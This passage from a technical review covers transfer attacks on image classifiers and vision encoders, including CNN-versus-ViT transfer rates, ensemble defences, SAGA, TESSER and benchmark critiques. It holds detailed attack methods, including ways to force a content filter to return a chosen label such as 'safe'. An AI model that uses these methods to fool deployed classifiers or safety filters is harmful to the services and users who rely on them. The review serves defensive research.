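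A service could also try to detect the probes or use several encoders at once. Fu and colleagues discuss both options but tested neither. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) combined three encoders in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, but to resist adversarial examples rather than to hide which encoders were in use.

### Fewer encoders than services

Knowing the encoder makes a service much easier to copy. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 pictures to a Food-101 service and trained copies on the labels it returned. A copy with the right encoder reached 49.1% accuracy. One with CLIP, the wrong encoder, reached 24.0%, and one trained from scratch reached 3.6%.

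Knowing the encoder also lets an attacker prepare adversarial examples without knowing the service's task. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, trained a generator to alter pictures so that their embeddings came close to that of one chosen image. A head that receives nearly the same embedding should return the chosen image's label. They tested ten encoders with classifiers for three datasets. Averaged over the encoders, the altered pictures got the intended label between 60.8% and 100% of the time, depending on the classifier's dataset and the one used to train the generator. All ten encoders were small ResNet-18s, so the rates for a large ViT may differ.

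Services with different owners, labels and purposes can thus share a weakness. One way to express the loss of variety is the effective number of encoders:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_e q_e^2}$$

where $q_e$ is the share of services that use encoder $e$. In an invented example, 60 of 100 services use one encoder, 20 use another, and the remaining 20 each have their own. There are 22 encoders, but the effective number is only about 2.5. An attacker who prepares pictures on the most common encoder could reach up to 60 services without identifying any of them.

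The real shares are unknown, but developers have a clear incentive to reuse encoders. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) explains that models combining vision and language often reuse the same or similar components because training new ones costs too much.

Image encoders vary enough that an attack computed on one may not work on another. *VEAttack* (2025) reports that, in captioning tests, attacks computed on the image encoders of two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, seldom worked on other models.

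### Shared weaknesses between robust components

Services with different components may still have similar weaknesses if their owners made them robust in similar ways. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) measured this for three kinds of component. Each test varied one component, kept any other components fixed, and tried attacks computed on one version against the others. The perturbation limit was 4 steps out of 255. The study did not examine how often services reuse the same encoder.

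| Component that differed | Components kept the same | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier (two CNNs and two transformers) | None | 5.8% on average |
| Purifier | ResNet-50 classifier | 80.4% on average |
| Adversarially trained image encoder | The rest of LLaVA | 6.0–11.8% |

A purifier processes a picture before classification to remove adversarial changes, for example by blurring it or regenerating it with a diffusion model. The 80.4% average includes one target with no purifier; the average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. The attacker in this test had full access to the ResNet-50 behind every purifier, so the result suggests that a secret purifier gives little protection once an attacker has identified the classifier behind it. Access to the classifier was not always enough, because the success rate against three of the diffusion purifiers was below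 10% when the attacker used a simple averaging filter as the surrogate purifier.

Attacks transferred between two of the robust encoders, FARE and SimCLIP, with little loss. They succeeded 11.6% to 11.8% of the time, compared with 12.8% to 13.8% when the attacker had the target encoder itself. Robust training may not be the only cause, since all three robust encoders are adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP and so also share an origin.

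Attacks computed on the original CLIP fooled the systems using these robust versions at most 0.6% of the time. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore make a service resistant to attacks that work on others using the same public encoder, even though the design is unchanged. But if many owners start from the same robust checkpoint, or from closely related ones, their services again share a weakness.

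## How well attacks carry over between convolutional networks and transformers

An attacker who cannot identify the target or its encoder has to guess which surrogate to use. A wrong guess matters much less if adversarial examples made on a CNN usually fool ViTs as well. Mahmood and colleagues made the first large measurement of this transfer in 2021.

### Models and attacks

The study compared ViTs with two kinds of CNN: ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT), which build on the ResNet design. Only the ViTs and BiTs were pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset.

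The ImageNet experiments used seven models. In the ViTs' names, "B" and "L" stand for the base and large sizes, and 16 is the patch width in pixels. Two of the three ViTs share a design but take pictures of different sizes, 224 and 512 pixels across. BiT-152x4 has 152 layers, each four times the usual width. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100, used eight models, including the hybrid ViT-R50. The perturbation limit on both CIFAR datasets was about 8 steps out of 255, half the limit on ImageNet.

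For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues ran three attacks on the surrogate using 1,000 pictures and reported the highest of the three transfer rates. The attacks were PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM). FGSM takes a single large step instead of many small ones. MIM takes many steps but follows a running total of past gradients, which makes it less likely to get stuck on a quirk of the surrogate. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error of a transfer rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

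The two strongest of six white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights, cut the accuracy of every model to 0%. A low transfer rate therefore does not mean that the target is secure.

### The ImageNet results

Each row of the table is a surrogate and each column a target. The figures are transfer rates in percent.

| Surrogate | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-16 (512) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50x1 | BiT-152x4 |
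|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 |
| ViT-L-16 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 |
| ViT-L-16 (512) | 28.0 | 43.4 | – | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| BiT-50x1 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 |
| BiT-152x4 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – |

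(One sentence in the paper describes the rows and columns the other way round, but the caption and the examples in the text agree with this reading.)

Attacks carry over much better from ViTs to ResNets than from ResNets to ViTs. ViT-B-16's examples fooled ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, while ResNet-50's fooled ViT-B-16 only 23.8% of the time. Averaged over all such pairs, the rates were 37% and 24%. The asymmetry between ViT-B-16 and ResNet-50 appeared with all three attacks (PGD, MIM and FGSM), although the rates varied a lot. With PGD, they were only 21.0% and 7.3%. Switching from PGD to MIM or FGSM raised the rate about as much as reversing the direction of transfer.

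*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same asymmetry for images made by two query attacks. It suggests that the attacks mostly disturb local features, such as fine texture, which ViTs are less sensitive to.

The asymmetry also appears between models of nearly equal accuracy, so it can't be explained only by less accurate models being easier to fool. ResNet-50 classified 74.5% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 80.3% for ViT-B-16. But BiT-50x1 classified 79.9% correctly, and its asymmetry with ViT-B-16 was even larger (40.8% from the ViT to the BiT, 9.8% in the other direction). Part of the reason is that the BiTs were poor surrogates for every model, including each other.

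Convolutional networks and transformers could in principle have the same weaknesses, because a self-attention layer can reproduce a convolution exactly if each of its heads always attends to a patch at one fixed offset. The transfer rates suggest that trained ViTs mostly don't do anything like this.

### Training recipe and picture size

BiT and ResNet models are both convolutional, but attacks often failed to carry over between them. Adversarial examples made on the BiT models fooled the ResNets 12–25% of the time, less often than examples made on most of the ViTs did. Examples made on the ResNets fooled BiT-152x4 about a quarter of the time and BiT-50x1 just over half the time.

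A later experiment makes it less likely that CNN series simply differ too much from one another for attacks to transfer. *Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer between twelve CIFAR-10 models. Attacks made on VGG-16 transferred to a ResNet-20 at a rate of 83.1%, and attacks made on the ResNet-20 transferred to VGG-16 at 82.2%, although the two models belong to quite different series. Attacks made on the BiT model transferred to VGG-16 and ResNet-20 at only 6.1% and 9.7%, and attacks made on those two transferred to the BiT model at 21.5% and 29.3%.

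Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in spiking networks, whose units exchange on-off pulses instead of continuous values. They suspect that attacks carried over poorly between spiking networks and BiT because BiT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and takes input images of an unusual size. The same factors could explain poor transfer between BiT and ordinary CNNs. But BiT also differs from ResNet in design, including the type of normalisation, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the training recipe.

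The CIFAR-10 results from 2021 also suggest that pretraining affects transfer. Examples made on the pure ViTs fooled the BiTs 43–62% of the time, while those made on the ResNets did so only 11–23% of the time. An attacker targeting one of these convolutional BiTs would therefore have done better with a transformer as the surrogate than with an ordinary CNN. On ImageNet, however, BiT-50x1 was easier to fool with examples from a ResNet than from a ViT, and the choice between them made almost no difference for BiT-152x4.

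In a smaller experiment, Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and had the target, a ViT-L-16, label them. The attacker then trained a surrogate model on the labeled images.

| Surrogate | Attack success against ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 15.6% |
| ViT-B-32 without pretraining | 7.6% |
| ViT-B-32 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 47.0% |

An attacker who correctly guessed "transformer" but did not know about the pretraining would have done worse than one who guessed the wrong family. Transformers need a lot of data to learn well, which may be why the one trained from scratch was a poor surrogate.

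Input size can matter as much as model family. The ViT-L-16 that takes 512-pixel images is a larger relative of ViT-B-16, but its adversarial examples fooled ViT-B-16 only 28.0% of the time, about the same as for ResNet-50. An altered image has to be resized for a model with a different input size, which may blur the alteration.

### What knowing the family is worth

Suppose the target is either ViT-L-16 or ResNet-50, with equal probability, and the attacker can choose ViT-B-16 or ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

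| Surrogate | Against ViT-L-16 | Against ResNet-50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.1% | 44.0% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.1% | 89.4% | 55.8% |
| The one from the target's family | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.3% |

An attacker who doesn't know the model family does best with the ViT, which will succeed 66.6% of the time. Learning the family raises the success rate to 89.3%.

If the probability of a transformer is $p$ instead of one half, the two surrogates do equally well when

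$$89.1p+44.0(1-p)=22.1p+89.4(1-p)$$

which gives $p\approx0.40$. The ViT is the better guess whenever the chance of a transformer exceeds about 40%. At that point ignorance is also most expensive, costing about 27 points. If nine targets in ten are transformers, it costs only 4.5.

If an attacker is equally likely to misidentify the family of either target, acting on the identification beats always using the ViT only when it is right more than about 60% of the time. The required accuracy is much lower than in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, where the uninformed attacker had a mixed ensemble of surrogates and predicting the series added only 3.5 points.

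The example assumes one surrogate and one attempt. If the service allows a second attempt, the attacker can send the version of the picture made with the ViT and, if it fails, the one made with the ResNet. One or the other will work in at least 89% of cases, whichever family the target belongs to. Knowing the family is therefore most useful when a failed attempt has consequences, for instance when the service blocks the account.

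Each target in the example also has a closely related model among the surrogates. If the two possible targets are instead ViT-L-16 (512) and BiT-152x4, with the other five models as surrogates, the best surrogate for the first is the 224-pixel ViT-L-16, at 64.5%. For the second, a CNN, the best is ViT-B-16, at 27.4%, with the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 close behind at 26.9%. An attacker who always uses the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 therefore loses about a quarter of a point on average by not knowing the target's family. Knowing that a target is convolutional helps only if the attacker has a CNN that resembles it.

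Other evidence favours a ViT as the default guess. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2023) found that attacks computed on three ViT surrogates still transferred well to CNNs, whereas adding CNN surrogates raised the success rate against CNNs but not against ViTs. How much a wrong guess lowers the success rate also depends on the attack method. Some methods, such as those in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) and *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025), specifically aim to make attacks computed on ViTs transfer better.

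### Choosing a model at random

Because attacks transfer between ViTs and BiTs at low rates, a service could defend itself by keeping one of each and picking one at random to classify each picture it receives. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with ViT-L-16 and the largest BiT available for each dataset. They also considered flagging every picture on which the two models disagree, but that would flag many harmless pictures.

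If an altered picture fools only one of the two models, it succeeds half the time. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly suffers, since both models are good. The pair classified 98.2% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, 92.8% on CIFAR-100 and 85.4% on ImageNet.

Against attackers who did not know the models, the pair had much higher robust accuracy than a single model. Robust accuracy is the share of correctly classified pictures that stay correctly classified under attack. The first attacker used RayS, a query attack that uses only the top label, with up to 10,000 queries per picture. Against it, the pair raised robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10, 73 on CIFAR-100 and 32.1 on ImageNet.

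These gains may not come from mixing model families. An attack that always fooled one of the two models would leave robust accuracy at 50% or less. On both CIFAR datasets the gain alone exceeds 50 percentage points, so RayS must often have failed to fool either model, even though it easily fools each kind on its own (on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 14.5% for ViT-L-16 alone and 3.7% for BiT-101x3 alone). A likely reason is the random switching between models. RayS searches for the point where the label changes, and the search goes wrong if the same image can get two different labels. Switching randomly between two ViTs might disrupt the search in much the same way.

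An attacker who suspected random switching could send each picture several times and accept it only if every answer was wrong. If each picture were sent five times, one that fools only one of the models would be accepted about 3% of the time. The attack would need up to five times as many queries, but its feedback would again be consistent. Sending a difficult photograph repeatedly would also reveal the switching.

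The second attacker used a pretrained ViT-B-32 as a surrogate and trained it on the labels the defence gave to the full CIFAR-10 training set. The pair had a robust accuracy of 57% against this attacker, 26.2 points more than a single model. CNN surrogates were less effective.

This result may also overstate the defence's strength. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 transfer measurements, examples made on an ordinary ViT-B-32 fooled ViT-L-16 75.5% of the time and BiT-101x3 62.0% of the time. Against a defence that chooses between those two models at random, they would succeed about 69% of the time without any queries, leaving a robust accuracy of about 31%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a defender should plan for the stronger attack. On ImageNet, by the same calculation, examples made on the 224-pixel ViT-L-16 would succeed against the pair about 46% of the time.

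### Attacking both models at once

The defence fails against an attacker who has the weights of both models. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which Mahmood and colleagues designed for this purpose, works like PGD but follows a blend of two gradients:

$$G=\alpha_c\,\nabla_x L_c+\alpha_v\,\phi\odot\nabla_x L_v$$

$L_c$ and $L_v$ are the losses of the CNN and the ViT, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_v$ are weights the attacker sets. The attention map $\phi$ shows how strongly each part of the picture influences the ViT's output. To compute it, the attacker multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and applies the result to the picture. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the ViT's gradient counts most where the ViT's attention is strongest.

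SAGA succeeded against the random pair 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. (The detailed ImageNet figures in the paper's supplement imply a slightly lower rate, 87.3%.)

SAGA works well only if the two models' gradients are weighted correctly. With equal weights on CIFAR-10, it fooled the BiT 99.9% of the time but the ViT only 5.1% of the time. The attack keeps only the sign of the blended gradient at each pixel, so the model with the larger gradient determines nearly every change. The attack worked well with a weight of 0.9998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for the BiT.

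On ImageNet, an attack on the ViT alone always fools the ViT and fools the BiT 26.3% of the time. An attack on the BiT alone always fools the BiT and fools the ViT 13.5% of the time. If the service picks either model with equal probability, the attacker does best to attack the ViT and would succeed 63% of the time. The service could lower this to 60% by using the ViT for 46% of pictures and the BiT for the rest, which makes the two attacks equally effective. SAGA, the blended attack, fooled the ViT 86.7% of the time and the BiT 88.0% of the time, so no choice of odds would bring its success rate below 86.7%.

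The attack's success then depends on whether the attacker can identify the two models in use. An attacker who identifies both as public checkpoints can run SAGA on them. Maho and colleagues did not test their fingerprinting method on a service that alternates between models, and inconsistent answers would make matching harder.

### Later tests of mixed ensembles

Xu and colleagues removed the need to set SAGA's weights by hand with an attack that adjusts them at every step, separately for each picture and pixel. On CIFAR-10 it fooled both ViT-L-16 and a spiking ResNet 96.8% of the time, compared with 23.9% for SAGA with equal weights. Some of that improvement comes from better estimates of the spiking network's gradients. They tested the new attack only on pairs that include a spiking network, so it is unknown how much it would improve on a well-tuned SAGA against a ViT and a BiT.

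On the defender's side, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, replaced the even odds with calculated ones. They treat the choice of model as a game against an attacker who knows every model in the collection. Let $r_{d,a}$ be the robust accuracy of defence $d$ against attack $a$. The defender chooses the probability $\lambda_d$ of using each defence so as to maximise the worst result:

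$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{a}\ \sum_d \lambda_d\, r_{d,a}$$

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves this quickly. The collection also changed, from two undefended models to a set that includes an adversarially trained ResNet and ViT, classifiers that randomly transform each picture, and spiking networks.

The resulting ensemble had a robust accuracy of 63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45% for the best single defence. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 24.5% and 11%. When the ensemble could also reject suspicious pictures, robust accuracy rose to 82.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.4% on Tiny ImageNet, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 96.2% to 82.9% and from 72.6% to 67.3%, respectively.

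Mixing can therefore help even against a fully informed attacker, if some members are robust on their own. These figures are for the attacks that Rathbun and colleagues included, among them a blended attack on several models at once. A new attack could lower them, as has happened with other ensembles. In 2024, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* re-examined a method that combines answers from several layers of one network. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, which a better attack reduced to 11%. According to the paper, all practical defences that combine such techniques have been broken, except those based on adversarial training.

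A third design blends the models' answers instead of choosing between them. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combined a standard ConvNeXt V2, which is a CNN, with an adversarially trained Swin-L, which is a transformer. The standard model contributes only its top label, and the robust model contributes a probability for each label. If the robust model has weight $\alpha$, its preferred label $k$ beats the standard model's label $j$ when

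$$h_k-h_j>\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

where $h_k$ and $h_j$ are the probabilities that the robust model gives to the two labels. With a weight of 0.8, for example, it needs a lead of 0.25. The method works because adversarially trained models tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On ordinary pictures an unsure robust model gives way to the more accurate standard one, while under attack a confident robust model can overrule a standard one that has been fooled. Bai and colleagues also adjust the robust model's scores to widen the difference in confidence.

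The blend reached 81.5% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 58.5% under strong white-box attack. Swin-L on its own has a robust accuracy of 59.6%, so the CNN improves accuracy on unaltered pictures but not robustness. The method does not require the two models to come from different families.

Djilani and colleagues tested nine defended models. The blend ranked second in white-box robustness, but seven black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled ResNets with plain adversarial training. The researchers think the blend's standard member is the cause, since attackers usually compute their examples on standard models that resemble it. A defender who adds a second family to confuse outsiders may therefore make the system easier for them to fool.

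Djilani and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained surrogate can help against a defended target from the other family. The GHOST attack fooled the transformer Swin-L 0.53% of the time with a standard WideResNet (a widened ResNet) as the surrogate, and 8.16% of the time with an adversarially trained WideResNet.

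## Attacks designed to work on both families

The transfer rates that Mahmood and colleagues measured in 2021 came from general-purpose attacks. Since then, researchers have designed attacks specifically to transfer between CNNs and ViTs. If one of these worked equally well on both, an attacker would gain little from knowing which family the target model belongs to.

Most of the new designs address a form of overfitting in which an attack that follows the surrogate's gradient for many steps starts to exploit details that only the surrogate has. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and ran many of them under the same conditions. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the simplest iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but a ViT only 7.5% of the time.

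### Three early ideas

*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) turned one ViT into many surrogates. Every layer of a standard ViT produces vectors of the same length, so the final classification step can also read the output of an earlier layer. A ViT with 12 layers then acts as 12 classifiers of increasing depth, and the attack tries to fool all of them at once:

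$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{l=1}^{12} L\big(h(r_l(z_l(x+\delta))),\,y\big)$$

Here $z_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $h$ is the shared classification step. A small trained module $r_l$ adapts the layer's output, because the early layers were not trained to produce output that $h$ can use. A change that fools all 12 classifiers is less likely to depend on a quirk of the last layer.

The second attack, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves out part of the gradient. In self-attention, the new vector of patch $i$ is $z_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, so a change to the picture can act on it in two ways:

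$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}=\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial v_j}{\partial x}+\sum_j v_j\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial x}$$

The first sum describes how the values change, and the second how the attention weights change. The attack drops the second sum, on the theory that attention patterns are specific to each model. It also alters only a random subset of patches at each step, so that the perturbation does not depend on all the patches working together. *TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports that ignoring the attention gradients raised the average success rate of attacks built on a ViT-B/16 surrogate from 29.0% to 38.8% against CNNs, and from 49.9% to 62.8% against other transformers and hybrids.

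Momentum integrated gradients (2023) works with any surrogate. An ordinary gradient describes the network's behaviour only in the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, where it can be erratic. The integrated gradient averages over a path from a neutral picture $b$, such as a black one, to the real picture:

$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(b+t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $F$ is the network's score for a category and $x_i$ is one colour value. The result estimates how much each colour value contributes to the score. Two networks may agree on which parts of a picture show a dog even if their local gradients differ. The attack adds up these estimates from step to step, as the momentum method MIM does with ordinary gradients.

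### TESSER and the choice of surrogate

Guesmi and Shafique's attack, TESSER, starts from a transformer or hybrid and makes three changes. It sets the attention gradients to zero in the deeper layers, where attention tends to be most specific to the model, and weakens the remaining gradients. It blurs the altered picture slightly at every step, because fine-grained noise tends to transfer poorly. It also rescales each patch's gradient according to the patch's importance, which it estimates from the length of the patch's vector:

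$$s_i=\gamma+\lambda(1-\hat\alpha_i)$$

The importance $\hat\alpha_i$ runs from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings. Guesmi and Shafique intend the formula to favour important patches, but as printed it gives those patches the smallest factor unless $\lambda$ is negative. The published explanation of why this step works may therefore be wrong.

TESSER was tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives average success rates in percent, calculated from the paper's results for individual target models, excluding the surrogate. The defended CNNs had undergone an early form of adversarial training.

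| Surrogate | Other transformers and hybrids | Undefended CNNs | Defended CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.8 | 58.8 | 46.6 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 54.9 |
| PiT-B | 90.1 | 83.3 | 57.1 |
| Visformer-S | 75.6 | 81.7 | 55.7 |

PiT and Visformer, which borrow elements of CNN design, were the best surrogates against CNNs. With PiT-B as the surrogate, the attacker succeeded more than 80% of the time against either family. Guesmi and Shafique used no CNN surrogates, so they did not test transfer from CNNs to transformers.

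The improvement over earlier attacks is smaller than the paper reports. Its headline average of 86.88% against transformers and hybrids includes each surrogate's success against itself, which is always 100%, while the averages for rival attacks do not. Without those results, TESSER averages 85.0% and the best rival, Adaptive Token Tuning (ATT), averages 80.4%. Against undefended CNNs, TESSER averaged 74.4% and ATT 67.6%, a difference of 6.8 points, but Guesmi and Shafique report a difference of 10.9%.

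The choice of surrogate made a larger difference. Replacing ViT-B/16 with PiT-B raised TESSER's success rate against CNNs by 24.5 points.

### Features learned without labels

DSVA, a 2025 method, trains a generator, which is a network that produces a perturbation for any picture in a single pass. The perturbations are designed to change the features that two transformers, DINO and MAE, extract from the picture. Both transformers were trained without labels. DINO was trained to produce similar features for different views of the same picture, and its features mostly describe overall structure. MAE was trained to reconstruct hidden patches, and its features capture more local detail. Since neither transformer was trained on a particular set of categories, the perturbations should depend less on how one classifier separates its labels.

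In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DSVA averaged 84.5% against four CNNs but only 53.0% against four transformers, although its guidance came entirely from transformers. An older generator, LTP, did better against every model except the plain ViT, where it scored 53.5% and DSVA 56.3%. LTP may have used one or more of the CNNs as surrogates, which would inflate its results against that family.

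### Both directions in one benchmark

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks from each family against the other. They used 1,000 pictures, a limit of 16 steps out of 255, and eight undefended models: four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four models they class as transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The table shows averages of their success rates in percent, again excluding the surrogate.

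| Surrogate | Attack | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Momentum (MIM) | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Momentum integrated gradients | 61.6 | 38.5 |
| ResNet-50 | MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT, specially trained | All layers as classifiers | 69.2 | 56.4 |
| ViT | No attention gradients, random patches | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| ViT | ATT | 70.1 | 75.0 |
| ViT | LL2S | 84.3 | 85.8 |

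The early ideas left a wide gap when going from CNNs to transformers, but the two strongest attacks on ResNet-50 largely closed it. MEF searches for a "flat" region, where the surrogate's loss is high for the altered picture and all nearby ones. Another network's decision boundaries lie in slightly different places, and it is more likely to misclassify an altered picture from a flat region. OPS collects gradients through many combinations of image transformations and random perturbations. The resulting perturbation has to work under all these conditions, which makes it less dependent on how one network processes a picture.

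A surrogate from the target's family no longer gave a clear advantage. MEF on ResNet-50 fooled PiT, Visformer and Swin 85.9% of the time on average. LL2S, which creates varied versions of a ViT by thinning out and rearranging its attention, fooled the same three 85.8% of the time. OPS on ResNet-50 reached 96.2%. The plain ViT was the hardest of the four transformers to fool from ResNet-50, but OPS still succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 14.5% for MIM.

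Forcing a particular wrong label is harder. L2T, the best attack on ResNet-50 in this test, chooses the most useful combination of transformations at each step. It produced the intended label 82.8% of the time on the other CNNs and 73.7% on the transformers, but only 41.5% on the plain ViT. An attacker who wants a filter to return a specific label, such as "safe", may therefore still benefit from knowing the model's family.

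### Problems with comparing attacks

The success rates also depend on how researchers run the tests. Using ATT with a ViT surrogate against Inception-v3, under the same limit, Guesmi and Shafique measured a success rate of 53.3%, and Wang and colleagues measured 63.0%. That difference is larger than TESSER's lead over ATT.

Wang and colleagues found that several attacks do worse than older ones left out of their developers' comparisons. For example, AdaMSI-FGM averaged 39.9% over 13 targets, while the older VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%. Developers of attacks that transform the picture often compared them only with attacks that adjust the gradient, which are generally weaker.

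Wang and colleagues also criticise the common practice of testing pictures with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file cannot store. They recommend saving each picture as a PNG or JPEG first, as a real attacker would have to, and using newer weights for the ResNets, because the older ones are easier to fool. They want researchers to report how much computation an attack uses, since many of the best attacks compute gradients for numerous copies of each picture. This is practical for an attacker who prepares a few pictures, but it makes it hard to tell whether an attack is better designed or just uses more computation.

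Their own success rates should also be interpreted with caution, because they are plain error rates, which include mistakes the model would make without an attack. The benchmark's adversarially trained target had an error rate of at least 38.4% under every untargeted attack, even the weakest, and most of that was probably its ordinary error rate.

### Why a mixed ensemble can replace knowledge of the family

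An attacker can also use surrogates from both families together. The usual method maximises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,L_k(x+\delta,y)$$

A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose each CNN's gradient is the sum of three perpendicular parts: $s$, which all image models share; $c$, which only CNNs share; and a part unique to that network. A ViT's gradient likewise consists of $s$, a part $v$ common to ViTs, and a unique part. If the unique parts are independent and equally large, averaging $K$ gradients shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt K$. With 16 surrogates, they shrink to a quarter of their size.

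Averaging the gradients of many CNNs leaves approximately $s+c$, and averaging those of an even mixture of CNNs and ViTs leaves $s+\tfrac12c+\tfrac12v$. If $s$, $c$ and $v$ are equally long and we ignore the target's unique part, these averages align with the target's gradient as follows, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

| Surrogates | CNN target | ViT target |
|---|---|---|
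| Only CNNs | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Only ViTs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both in equal numbers | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The mixture aligns slightly less well than the right family would, but much better than the wrong one. The photograph experiment by Oh and colleagues had a similar outcome for series of CNNs. In practice the attacker also has to balance the gradients, because one model's gradient can dominate the others, as happened with SAGA.

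*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general theory, adapted from the mathematics of how well a trained model performs on new data. The surrogates correspond to the training examples, and the unknown target corresponds to the new data. The paper splits the shortfall in transfer into terms that include how vulnerable the models are to the altered picture and how diverse the ensemble is. The analogy also suggests that an attacker who uses only CNNs is poorly prepared for a ViT, just as a classifier trained only on photographs is poorly prepared for sketches.

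Adding surrogates from one family can still help against the other. With the momentum attack, Wang and colleagues fooled the four transformers 22.8% of the time using ResNet-50 alone and 54.4% using all four CNNs. They did not test an ensemble of CNNs and transformers, but Liu and colleagues' large ensembles included both.

The choice of surrogates seems to matter much more than how they are weighted. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods which adjust the weights or gradients outperform a plain average, but their results hardly support this. Over all 13 targets, the plain average scored 66.8%, while the four methods they cite scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. MBA, which fine-tunes a surrogate to create many slightly different versions of it, did better, at 74.1%.

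### TransferBench: surrogates matter more than queries

Some ensemble attacks query the target and use its outputs to adjust the weight given to each surrogate model. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (BASES, 2022) reports successful targeted attacks with 20 surrogates and an average of three queries, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed. If a few queries were enough to find the right mixture of surrogates, an attacker would not need to identify the architecture first.

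*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) found that such results depend on favourable test conditions. It compared eight of these methods with simple baselines on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods' developers had used between three and 20 surrogates. The tests included surrogates that resembled the target, surrogates that were different kinds of model, and adversarially trained targets.

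The ensembles worked well when the surrogates were similar to the target, but success rates fell sharply when they were not. In the harder tests, the specialised methods did worse than the baselines. Brau and colleagues conclude that the similarity between surrogates and target, rather than the algorithm's design, accounts for most of the reported success.

This is consistent with the case for mixed ensembles. In the simplified model above, a mixture helps because it contains surrogates from the target's family. Variety among the surrogates helps little if none resembles the target. An attacker who knows nothing about the target should therefore cover the likely architectures before spending effort on weights.

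Adjusting the weights in response to the target's answers never beat a plain average. Queries were more useful when they only checked whether an attempt had succeeded. The attacker can then make several attempts and stop at the first success, which is more likely to work than making a single attempt. An answer can therefore be useful even if it reveals nothing about the target's architecture.

A few queries may also help an attacker choose the surrogate. Maho (2023), in *How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack*, points out that attacks without a surrogate need thousands of queries to find a small perturbation. An attack with a poorly chosen surrogate can do even worse. Using queries to choose the surrogate is more modest than using them to recalculate an ensemble's weights, and it suits an attacker who is unsure of the target model's family.

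### Targets trained to resist attacks

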